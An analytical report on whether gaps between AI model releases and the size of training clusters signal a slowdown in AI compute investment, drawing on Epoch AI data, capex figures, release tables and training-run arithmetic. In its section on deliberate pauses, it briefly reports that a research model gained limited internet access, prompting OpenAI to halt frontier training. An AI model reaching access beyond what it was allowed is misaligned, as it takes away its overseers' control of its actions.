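# Model release intervals and training cluster size as signs of a slowdown in AI compute investment

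## How investment in computing becomes a released model

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train large neural networks on specialized chips, often tens of thousands at once, in data centers that draw as much electricity as a city. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) put the expected 2026 capital expenditure of the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, at nearly $700 billion. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Some of the $700 billion goes to data center leases and power contracts that will only yield capacity later.

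Forecasters want early warning of a slowdown in AI compute investment. The time between generations of leading models and the size of the chip clusters that train them are two signs that are easy to see from outside the companies. How much warning they can give depends on where they fall in the sequence from investment to a released model.

### From money to model

The sequence starts when a company commits funds. The company that pays for a data center is often not the one that trains models in it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trained its GPT-5.5 model at a site in Abilene, Texas, that runs on Oracle's cloud. SpaceX rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI. The same cluster can therefore appear as capital spending in one company's accounts and as a rental expense in another's. Epoch AI estimates that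 OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing capacity for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

Once the money is in place, the builder orders chips, secures power and builds the data center. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a data center that draws a gigawatt, roughly the consumption of a million US homes, takes about two years to build. The lead time, from the decision to build until first use, is usually the longest delay between investment and a model's release.

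Once the chips are running, a developer can join some or all of them into a training cluster, a group of chips that work together on one training run, at one site or several. Chips differ a lot in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak speed. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The largest known data center now holds about 1.5 million, though a training cluster inside it may use only some of them.

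Experiments come next and take most of the research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. Final runs made up 9.6 percent of the spending at OpenAI in 2024 (about $500 million out of $5 billion), and 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest went to tests at various scales, synthetic data generation and models that were never released. Because companies pay for this work months before a release, Denain and Wu matched the two Chinese companies' spending to models released a quarter later. The sample is tiny and the error bars are wide, but the estimates would have to be very wrong for final runs to be the main expense.

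The final training run, which produces the released model, has two stages. The first, pretraining, is general training on a very large dataset. Post-training then shapes and improves the result, often by reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the training procedure reinforces the attempts that score well. Most language models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. That changed around September 2024, when researchers found ways to use much more compute effectively in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

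The last stage is testing and release, which can happen in steps. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in phases and also pressure-tested its safeguards. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations first in September 2026, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. Some releases bring a new model generation, meaning a new base model or a stated multiple of the previous compute, while others only update an existing base model. A release interval, the time between two successive releases, is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst states which releases count.

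After release, running the model for its users (inference) competes with training for the same chips. Final training runs are therefore a small part of what the money buys, though release intervals and training cluster size both depend heavily on them. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a finding that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used just 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. Even if those three labs had served no users and had given final runs the same 23 percent share as MiniMax, those runs would have taken only about 7 percent of the world total.

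### The arithmetic of a training run

How much computing a run involves follows from four quantities. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give the relation in this form:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Analysts measure training compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and chip speed in FLOP per second. Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. It is well below 100 percent because chips wait for memory and for each other; Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs.

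Take 100,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40 percent utilization for 100 days. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

The training run in the example is about 17 times larger than that of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest known run in Epoch AI's mid-2026 summary was that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The cluster in the example would take 145 days to match it.

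The number of chips is only one of the four factors that determine training compute, and the others can vary a lot. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which are faster than H100s, so the chip count alone understates the cluster's computing power. Low utilization can make the count overstate training compute. Denain and Wu assume utilization of 15 to 35 percent for pretraining but far less for reinforcement learning, because much of that stage consists of running the model to produce attempts. At 10 percent, the same 100,000 H100s would do only about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in their 100 days, a three-quarters drop in training compute with every chip still running.

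The published compute totals are also rough. Epoch AI grades its estimates by whether their 90 percent range extends a factor of 3, 10 or about 30 in either direction. GPT-4 is its example of the loosest grade, because the estimate relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and the training duration. If one flagship model appears to have used half the compute of the one before, and neither developer disclosed the figures, the difference may be entirely estimation error.

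### Where past growth came from

Epoch AI used the same relation to split past growth into its factors for 63 frontier models released since 2018. "Frontier" commonly means either the most capable models at a given time or the ones trained with the most compute. Epoch AI used the second meaning and included models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released. It left out models that developers had only fine-tuned from an existing base. It then fitted an exponential trend to each factor.

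| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | about 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | about 27% |

The shares compare the logarithms of the growth rates, since the factors multiply. Together, the three rates give growth of about 3.6 times a year, a little under the 4.2 times that Epoch AI gets by fitting training compute directly. The figures differ because many developers disclose only some of the numbers, so each row draws on a somewhat different set of models. Utilization also seems to have grown, by a factor of perhaps 1.1 a year, but only 22 models had usable figures and Epoch AI left utilization out of the main analysis. When Epoch AI narrowed the sample to the top five models, the share of growth from more chips rose to nearly half.

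Chip speed fits a smooth curve least well, because it jumps with each hardware generation and then stays flat. A cluster record may stand for a few quarters just because the next chip has not shipped yet.

Cluster capacity, the product of chip count and chip speed, grew by about 2.4 times a year on these figures, which accounts for two thirds of the growth in training compute. The other third came from longer training runs, which also affect release intervals because they delay the finished model. Algorithms and chips keep improving, so beyond a certain run length a developer would do better to start later with better tools. Epoch AI puts that limit at around nine months and expects frontier language models to reach it in about 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029.

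If training runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow by a factor of 2.4 a year instead of 3.6, even though no developer had cut its planned spending. To keep up the old pace, developers would have to multiply the number of chips per run by 2.6 each year instead of 1.7.

### Three things people call a slowdown

That last case is easy to confuse with a fall in investment. The table below uses invented numbers to compare three situations that look identical for the first three years and differ in the fourth.

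| Year | Spending cut: spending ($bn) | Slower spending growth: spending ($bn) | Training slowdown: spending ($bn) | Training slowdown: largest run (10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 4 |
| 3 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 16 |
| 4 | 300 | 500 | 800 | 24 |

In a spending cut, companies spend less than the year before. With slower spending growth, they still spend more each year, but the growth rate falls, here from 100 percent to 25 percent. In a training slowdown, spending keeps doubling, but the largest run grows by half instead of quadrupling. For the forecast, an investment slowdown means a lasting fall in the growth rate of spending, which includes a spending cut and slower spending growth but not a training slowdown alone.

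The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5 times a year, down from roughly 6 times in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The chips' performance per dollar also grew about 1.5 times a year, so spending on them probably still grew quickly, by roughly 1.7 times a year. There are hints of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI finds them statistically insignificant and notes that they may reflect a lull between chip generations.

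The training slowdown also has a precedent. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier. Meanwhile, OpenAI's projected annual spending on research compute was rising from about $5 billion to about $9 billion, and construction continued.

The table shows spending falling in year 4, but installed capacity still grows that year because chips stay in place after a company has paid for them. The companies have spent $700 billion in total by the end of year 3 and $1,000 billion by the end of year 4. If few old chips retire, capacity grows by more than 40 percent in year 4, even without counting improvements in chips. A company could easily switch on a record cluster that year.

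### Why clusters and releases normally come too late

Economists sort indicators by when they turn. The Conference Board's *How Are Business Cycles Measured?* (2022) defines leading indicators as those that move ahead of the business cycle and coincident indicators as those that move in tandem with it. *Lagging, Leading, And Coincident Indicators* defines lagging indicators as those that generally turn after a recession or recovery has begun. These labels are relative to a reference point, which here is the growth of spending on AI compute. An indicator leads if it tends to turn before that growth does.

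Older research on factories shows the order in which to expect the stages of investment to turn. *Indicators and Stages of Investment in Plant and Equipment*, by the economist Victor Zarnowitz (1973), distinguishes the commitment to invest (the order or contract) from the expenditure that follows as suppliers deliver. Commitments tend to turn before the wider economy, and expenditures after it. Completed projects come later still. Zarnowitz cites Arthur Burns's observation that the number of newly finished factories peaks when a contraction is well under way. *Composite Indexes of Leading, Coincident, and Lagging Indicators* (Zarnowitz, 1992) reports that in US business cycles from 1953 to 1982, contracts and orders for plant and equipment turned down an average of seven months before the economy did, but had no dependable lead at the bottom of recessions.

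A training cluster appears late in the investment process, and a model release comes later still. Suppose a company decides in January 2027 to order no more data centers. Sites already under construction would keep opening until about the start of 2029. A model trained at the last of them might come out in the second half of 2029, after a 100-day training run and some months of post-training and testing. The company's spending would have started to fall in 2027 or 2028, as it finished paying for earlier orders, but anyone tracking clusters and releases would have seen new records throughout.

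Real companies can shorten the delay by cancelling orders or renting capacity that someone else has built. But Zarnowitz (1973) expected lags to lengthen late in an expansion, when equipment makers are working at their limits, and pointed out that a backlog of old contracts can keep builders busy long after new investment has dropped. A new model can also reflect an old investment decision. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which used 100,000 chips, there were already plans to bring 400,000 online for whatever came next, as PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reported from a post by Nvidia's chief executive.

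So by default both signs lag. There seem to be only two ways in which they could lead, and both are hypotheses.

One possibility is that release intervals and training cluster size reveal what a company privately expects. A developer learns from its own experiments, months before outsiders do, whether a much bigger run looks worthwhile. It also chooses the size and start date of its next run after the chips are in place, so it can change those choices much faster than it can change a construction program. If its managers come to doubt that larger runs are worthwhile, they might train on part of the cluster and use the rest for inference, or delay the next generation, while payments on old orders are still rising. Cluster size or release intervals would then change before spending did. This is useful only if the same doubts later reduce the company's orders, and if outsiders can distinguish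 doubt from every other reason for a small or late run. OpenAI chose a smaller run for GPT-5 even as its compute budget rose, which Epoch AI attributes to better returns from post-training and pressure from rivals.

The other possibility is that disappointing models cause the cut. The developer may be as confident as ever, but its investors, lenders and cloud suppliers see a late or weak model, expect less revenue from it, and commit less to the next round. Zarnowitz (1973) describes a similar mechanism in Wesley Mitchell's business-cycle theory, where expected profits drive new commitments, and commitments start to fall while spending is still rising. In this case, funding would depend on the model's quality and sales. A long release interval would matter only to the extent that it came with disappointment, and a developer that took an extra year to release an excellent model might find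 it easier to raise money.

Even if a sign did turn first, that would not show which hypothesis was correct, if either. An electricity shortage could both delay a model and slow construction, even if managers and investors had not changed their minds. But the two hypotheses predict different patterns of cuts. If private expectations matter most, the company whose run was small or late should cut orders first. If disappointment matters most, financing should tighten after a particular release, and the cuts could spread to every company that depends on the same investors, including those whose own models did well.

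## The time between model generations

OpenAI took 392 days to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Segreto calculated in *The Release Clock* (2026) that the company released a flagship model every 35 days on average in the first half of 2026. LM Market Cap's *AI Model Release Tracker*, which counts every variant, including small and specialized ones, reports an average gap of four days over the 180 days to early November. These intervals cover the same company at about the same time, but the longest is about 100 times the shortest because they count different sets of models.

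The common rules for counting releases can disagree even about whether the gaps are growing or shrinking.

### Numbered generations

OpenAI's numbered models make the longest series.

| Model | Release date | Days since the previous number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 11, 2018 | |
| GPT-2 | February 14, 2019 | 248 |
| GPT-3 | May 28, 2020 | 469 |
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | 1,020 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 877 |
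| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | 392 |

The time between model generations roughly doubled twice and then shrank twice. As of December 5, 2026, 93 days had passed since the latest generation. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17, 75 days into that gap. Its number marks it as an update, so it does not count as a new generation.

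OpenAI released GPT-5 more than three years earlier than it would have if the gap between generations had doubled again. Another doubling would have made the gap 2,040 days and put the release in October 2028.

The extrapolation rested on only two ratios. A more serious problem is that training compute keeps growing during a gap. At Epoch AI's trend of 4.2 times a year, compute grows about 55-fold in 1,020 days and about 3,000-fold in 2,040 days. For the gaps to keep doubling, OpenAI would have had to square the growth factor in compute with each generation and release no newly numbered model in between. No technical constraint requires that, and rivals would have been selling models trained with intermediate amounts of compute.

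Part of the long wait for GPT-4 also came from OpenAI's habit of holding back finished models. When the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, it used technology that was nearly a year old and already had a far more capable model, according to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. Once competitors had caught up, new models started to come out almost as soon as they finished training. This one-time change shortened the gap between releases without any change in how fast OpenAI could train models.

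Model version numbers are also a marketing choice. Obsolete argues that OpenAI could have called the reasoning model it announced in December 2024 GPT-5. The gap after GPT-4 would then have been 21 months instead of 29, with the same models.

Other companies' generations are harder to date. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026, nearly a year after Gemini 3, but at first only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use it (Mills, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, 2026). Everyone else got access on October 13 (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They are one underlying model with different safeguards, and Mythos 5 upgrades an earlier restricted model, Mythos Preview (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). An analyst could date the new generation from Mythos Preview, which few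 people could use, or from Fable 5, which was open to the public.

### All flagship releases

Segreto counted 67 flagship text and reasoning releases from seven developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI) between March 2023 and mid-July 2026. Models that a developer launched on the same day counted as one release.

| Period | Releases | Average gap, all seven | Anthropic | OpenAI |
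|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, from March | 8 | 38 days | | |
| 2024 | 12 | 29 days | 116 days | 103 days |
| 2025 | 24 | 14 days | 55 days | 52 days |
| 2026, to mid-July | 23 | 8 days | 29 days | 35 days |

Much of the fall in the combined gap comes from new entrants, as Segreto points out, although Anthropic and OpenAI also sped up a lot. At their 2026 rates, those two companies alone would release a model every 16 days, and adding the other five developers shortens the gap to eight days. The combined gap can therefore shrink without any company releasing models faster. It can also lengthen because a few weaker developers have run out of money, even if the biggest spenders carry on as before.

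Even the list of frontier releases is debatable. Segreto says Meta released no frontier language model after Llama 4 in April 2025. But *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), by the model-benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, includes Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 among the frontier launches of July 2026.

Counts that include more models don't clearly show a continuing acceleration. *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (Tunguz, 2026) found that the major developers' release rate was flat from November 2025 to August 2026, at about 20 models a month. The monthly totals in LM Market Cap's *Model Release Velocity* rise from 10 in January to 36 in April, fall to 13 in May, reach 59 in September and drop to 34 in October. These totals vary so much that the trend depends heavily on which start and end months are chosen.

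Releases of the very top models look slower in the second half of 2026 than in the first. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, GPT-6 Astra 56 days later and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was out by mid-September, when it appeared in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, and Globaia dates Fable 5.2 to November. The two gaps between Anthropic's releases since Fable 5 therefore average between 70 and 90 days.

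These gaps are two to three times as long as the averages for early 2026. Some of the difference probably comes from Segreto's looser definition of a flagship, and some comes from OpenAI scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra, which it did over security issues, according to Mills. If that model had come out halfway between the releases on either side of it, OpenAI's last two gaps would have been about 37 days each, almost the same as before.

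A stricter measure counts only releases that clearly advance the state of the art. Tunguz looked for gains of at least three points on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and found a median of about 3.5 months between them. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) tracks models that took the outright lead on a different index. The average of the last five gaps between new leaders fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026. Software compiled that report automatically, so its numbers are a rough guide at best, but one would expect such a rebound after the burst of early reasoning models.

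Segreto also extends the combined trend to one flagship release a day by about 2029, but warns readers not to believe it. Part of the recent acceleration came from developers replacing annual flagships with frequent small updates, a switch they can make only once. Although both datasets include OpenAI's releases, the GPT doubling gave a wait of years, while this trend gives a wait of hours.

### Time for training compute to grow tenfold

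It is also possible to ignore names and ask how long the largest known training run takes to grow tenfold. If training compute grows by a factor r each year, the answer in years is:

ln 10 / ln r

At Epoch AI's fitted trend of 4.2 times a year, training compute grows tenfold in 19 months. At the slightly lower rate of 3.6 times a year, which Epoch derives from separate factors, it takes 22 months. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) used a doubling time of 6.3 months, which gives 21 months. The largest known run grew at a similar rate, about 25-fold in the 28 months from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 4 in July 2025, or tenfold every 20 months.

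This series is much steadier than the other two and more directly connected to spending. If growth in training compute slowed to 2.4 times a year, the rate Epoch AI's figures imply once training runs stop getting longer, a tenfold increase would take 32 months.

The trouble starts when one tries to bring the series up to date. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its largest training run ever but gave no compute figure. *GPT 6*, an analyst's tracking page, estimates that pretraining ran from about January to July 2026. Suppose 100,000 Blackwell chips worked for those six months, each with a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second, at 30 percent utilization:

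100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 15,600,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP

That would be about 60 times GPT-4 after 42 months, or tenfold every 23 or 24 months. But the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three. At the high end, tenfold growth takes 19 months and nothing has changed since 2022. At the low end it takes 32 months, and the training slowdown is already here. (At that end GPT-6 Astra would also have used less compute than Grok 4, and the record would have stood since 2025.)

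### The gap that is still open

The latest gap in a series of releases is still open, and there is no good way to include it in a simple average. On January 1, 2023, the two finished gaps between GPT models averaged 359 days, but 948 days had already passed since GPT-3, so leaving out the open gap would have meant ignoring the longest one. Counting it as finished would have given an average of 555 days, which was still too low. GPT-4 came out 1,020 days after GPT-3, which brought the average to 579 days.

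The bias is worst for the most recent period. An average for half a year counts only the gaps that ended in those months, so a developer that releases nothing during them contributes no gap. According to Segreto's count, Meta had gone fifteen months without a frontier language model by July 2026, but the 2026 averages include none of that wait. A forecaster looking for a slowdown would want to see long gaps like this one, and the usual tables omit them until they end.

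People waiting for a release are prone to the opposite mistake. Long gaps take up more of the calendar than short ones, so a random day is more likely to fall in a long gap. The five finished GPT gaps average 601 days, but the gap around a random day between June 2018 and September 2026 averages 747 days. The current wait will therefore often feel unusually long even when the pace hasn't changed.

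Survival analysis, which medical statisticians developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends, correctly handles a gap that hasn't ended yet. It treats the current gap as "at least 93 days" and compares it only with earlier gaps that lasted that long. All five earlier gaps between GPT generations did, so the wait after GPT-6 Astra is not yet evidence of a slowdown.

### The best length for a training run

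The release interval would be a useful early sign of a slowdown if it depended on how much money developers expect to have. There is an argument that the length of a training run depends on this expectation.

A developer who must finish training by a fixed date has to decide when to start. Waiting brings faster chips, better algorithms and a bigger budget for the cluster, but leaves less time to train. Sevilla and colleagues modeled this choice as a simple optimization problem. Let T be the length of the run in years and g the rate at which the three improvements together raise the computing power that a new run can start with. Computing power here includes the effect of better algorithms, which get more out of the same number of FLOP.

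A run that starts T years before the deadline begins with less power than one that starts at the deadline, by a factor of exp(−gT). It then works at that level for T years. The total is proportional to:

T × exp(−gT)

The derivative with respect to T is (1 − gT) × exp(−gT). It is positive when T is below 1/g and negative above that, so the best length is T = 1/g. Here g is the sum of the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors, because those factors multiply.

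For illustration, let chips improve 1.49 times a year per dollar, algorithms 3 times, and spending on the cluster grow 2.5 times. Then g = 0.40 + 1.10 + 0.92 = 2.41, and the best run lasts 0.41 years, or about five months. Now change only the spending:

| Yearly growth in cluster spending | g | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2.41 | 5 months |
| 1.25 times | 1.72 | 7 months |
| No growth | 1.50 | 8 months |

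A developer that expects its budget to more than double next year has a strong reason to keep training runs short, because a long run ties it to this year's cluster. If it expects a flat budget, it has less to gain by waiting for a larger cluster and should train for longer. Because the choice depends on expected spending, runs could lengthen before any spending falls. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* likewise notes that runs could stretch beyond a year if developers expect slower technical progress or slowing investment.

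This is the best argument that longer intervals between models reveal an expected slowdown in investment. The mathematics is fine, but there are several reasons to doubt that anyone could use it.

Training for somewhat longer or shorter than the optimal time makes little difference. At the rates above, a developer that trained for eight months when five was best would still get 87 percent of the maximum. That loss matters less to a company than other concerns, such as beating a rival to market or having the model ready for a large customer, so a change in expected spending might not affect its plans at all.

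The calculation also assumes that the cluster stays the same throughout the run. If a developer can add chips during a run, it doesn't need to wait for next year's money before starting, because that money can buy chips for the same run. Sevilla and colleagues found that if only chips improve and spending grows, rising budgets then don't affect the best run length, which depends on hardware alone. If algorithms improve as well, some of the effect remains, because the developer has to choose a training method at the start. Solving their equation with the illustrative rates gives a best length of about 6.5 months with growing budgets and eight months without. The signal is therefore about a month and a half, compared with three months when the cluster is fixed.

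Algorithmic progress is a bigger source of confusion. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, with a confidence interval of 2 to 6. If spending still grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, the best run length falls from six months at the low end of that range to about four at the high end. Someone who saw runs lengthen by two months couldn't tell whether developers expected slower growth in spending or slower algorithmic progress.

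The formula also assumes a fixed deadline, although real developers can often release later. Sevilla and colleagues answer that many companies start runs at different times, and in any quarter the company whose run length was closest to the optimum will have the most compute-intensive model. This is a reasonable defense of the formula as a description of leading models, but it makes the formula less useful for forecasting. If competition selects the leading runs, they could have nearly the optimal length without any manager having thought about future budgets. Run lengths would then follow actual spending growth instead of anticipating it.

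### How long training runs have lasted

Epoch AI fitted a trend to the training times of 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by compute at its release. Runs got 1.4 times longer each year (90 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5). On that trend, they would reach the limit of about 8.6 months (interval 6 to 14) in May 2027. Epoch AI left spending growth out of this limit because it now thinks developers can add new chips during a run.

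Those figures imply that the trend line for pretraining time was at a little over two months in spring 2023 and should reach about seven and a half months in December 2026. GPT-6 Astra, with an estimated six months of pretraining by July 2026, is close to the line.

Training runs have been getting longer for years, more likely because early runs were far shorter than the optimum than because developers expected slower investment. Training for longer was a cheap way to use more compute, and developers gradually did this as they learned to keep large clusters running. If longer runs reflected expectations of slower investment, developers would have to have become more pessimistic every year since 2020, while spending on AI compute grew rapidly.

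The absolute length of training runs doesn't work as a sign of a slowdown either. According to the formula, the best length is five months when spending grows 2.5 times a year, so longer runs would imply that developers expect slower growth. The trend line passed five months in about October 2025, but OpenAI then committed roughly three times as much to computing capacity for 2026 as it had in 2025.

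If training runs at several developers at once suddenly began to lengthen by much more than 1.4 times a year, a change in expected spending would be one possible cause. But such a break in the trend would take a while to see, because 38 models in more than five years is fewer than eight a year, and developers often don't disclose how long they trained. By then, an investment slowdown could already show up in the companies' accounts.

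### Other reasons for a long or short gap

Training time is also only one factor in the interval between releases. A developer with overlapping runs can train each model for eight months and still release one every two months. GPT-6 Astra came out about eight months after its pretraining started, 13 months after GPT-5, and eight weeks after GPT-5.6.

Google's experience in 2026 is the clearest example of a long gap between models that was not caused by a cut in spending. In May its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised the next major model for June. Observers expected Gemini 3.5 Pro, which never came out. When analysts on the July earnings call asked why Google was so slow, Pichai replied that it was training a larger model and planned almost monthly updates once Gemini 4 arrived. IT之家's *皮查伊驳斥谷歌AI落后论调，透露Gemini 4将近乎按月迭代* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its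 capex plan by another $15 billion the same day. *Pichai Says Google Needs Gemini 4 To Compete At The Frontier* (Southern, 2026) reports that Pichai also named coding as an area to improve during the call.

This is also a small counterexample to the idea that a disappointing model leads to less investment. Investors were unhappy about the delay, but Alphabet still increased its spending. Alphabet can fund data centers from its other businesses, though, and a company that depends on outside funding might have found it harder to do the same.

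The known causes of Google's delay are mostly about people. According to Mills, Axios blamed it partly on poor morale at Google DeepMind. The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* reported that both co-leads of Gemini left for a new company in August, on the day Google named the executive who would build Gemini 4. The departures came too late to explain the missed June date, but a model of chips and budgets would not capture either them or the morale problem.

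Gemini 3.5 Pro and GPT-6.1 Astra also belong to a wider group of models that developers build but don't release. Developers spend money and use chips to build these models, but the models don't appear in the public record.

Post-training shortens the gaps between releases, because a developer can update an existing base model and give it a higher version number without a new pretraining run. *AI Releases Are Accelerating...Even More?* (prosperinai, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 in February, April and May 2026. The 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra were too few for another six-month pretraining run, so OpenAI must have either reused an older base model or had a second run going at the same time.

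Such updates can be real advances. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the top score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't use reasoning. When post-training improves models that much, companies have reason to release them more often, whether or not their clusters are growing.

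Competition pushes developers to release models in response to their rivals. Artificial Analysis counted six developers with a model above 50 on its index in mid-July 2026, up from two in early June. Four of the launches came within eight days of each other. Responding to rivals produces clusters like this, followed by quiet weeks, and neither has much to do with investment.

AI itself may be another cause of shorter gaps. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and management at the Wharton School, suggested that if models help even a little to improve their successors, developers with the best models should release faster over time and the rest should fall behind. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested this on release dates and found two developers accelerating and three that were not. That fits his suggestion, but the two might simply have had more staff or made more point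 releases. If Mollick is right, gaps could keep shrinking for a while after spending levels off.

### Deliberate pauses

In 2026 safety became a regular reason for delay. OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 for weeks after the US government raised cybersecurity concerns (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). According to Axios, OpenAI also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after determining that the model might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. *GPT 6* lists a two-week pause in the model's reinforcement learning, from August 14 to 28.

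OpenAI then took a broader pause. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). A short pause distorts the result more when an analyst counts more releases, because the intervals are shorter. Eleven days is only 3 percent of the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, but almost a third of the 35 days that OpenAI averaged between flagships earlier in the year.

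Future pauses may be longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. In the run-length formula, investment has its strongest effect when spending growth stops completely, which lengthens the best run by about 90 days, from five months to eight. A rule like Amodei's could therefore delay each generation by up to the same amount.

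Developers usually announce safety pauses, so a forecaster can subtract those days from the interval between models. This isn't possible for delays caused by staff problems or private doubts about budgets. The correction is imperfect, because a company with a weak model or dwindling funds might well prefer to call its delay a safety measure. A pause also may not reduce a developer's need for computing capacity at all, since the developer can use its chips to serve customers.

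### Shorter gaps with slower scaling

A longer gap between model generations may mean less investment, but gaps can also get shorter while scaling slows down.

If a developer announces a new generation whenever its training compute has grown by a factor of k, and compute grows by a factor of r each year, the gap between generations is ln k / ln r years. With k = 10 and r = 4.2, the gap is 19 months. If growth slows to r = 2.4 but the developer starts announcing a new generation every time compute doubles (k = 2), the gap falls to nine and a half months. Releases then come twice as often, and anyone looking only at release dates would think scaling had sped up, even though compute growth had slowed.

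A company that can't afford a training run ten times larger has good reason to make its current model better and cheaper to run, then sell it under a new number. Since GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI has concentrated on offering flagship-level performance at a fraction of the cost, as Keverenge described in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (2026). On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost, according to Rojas. Cheaper models are worth having at any budget, so this isn't evidence of financial trouble, but a company that was cutting back could produce the same kind of release.

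Faster research can have a similar effect. If algorithms began to improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, the best run length in the earlier example would drop from five months to a little under four. On the same cluster, each run would use about a fifth less compute and models would come out sooner, even if investment plans stayed the same. A short gap and a smaller run can occur together in practice, as with GPT-5, which came out a few months after GPT-4.5 and probably used less compute.

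For this reason, a release interval is hard to interpret without an estimate of how much compute each generation added. In the example with shorter gaps, two generations in 19 months multiply training compute by four, whereas a single generation under the older pattern multiplied it by ten in the same time.

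## The size of the largest training clusters

Developers rarely publish how much compute they used for a model, but they can't easily hide a large cluster. It needs a grid connection, several big buildings and rows of cooling units that show up in satellite images, so outsiders can estimate its size without the company's help. In late November 2026 Epoch AI covered 99 AI data centers and ranked Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest, at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

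That figure describes a data center, not a training cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometers, and share an operator or an owner of the chips, whether or not a network connects them. Most of the evidence on the largest clusters also describes data centers.

### From cooling units to chips

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts find sites through company announcements, news reports, permits and satellite images. Cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse.

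The analysts then count the cooling units, because almost all the electricity that goes into chips comes out as heat. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products gives the capacity of each unit from its type, size and fans. From there:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to chips, servers and network equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed almost exactly the same capacity.

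The next step converts power into chips:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × overhead for servers and other equipment)

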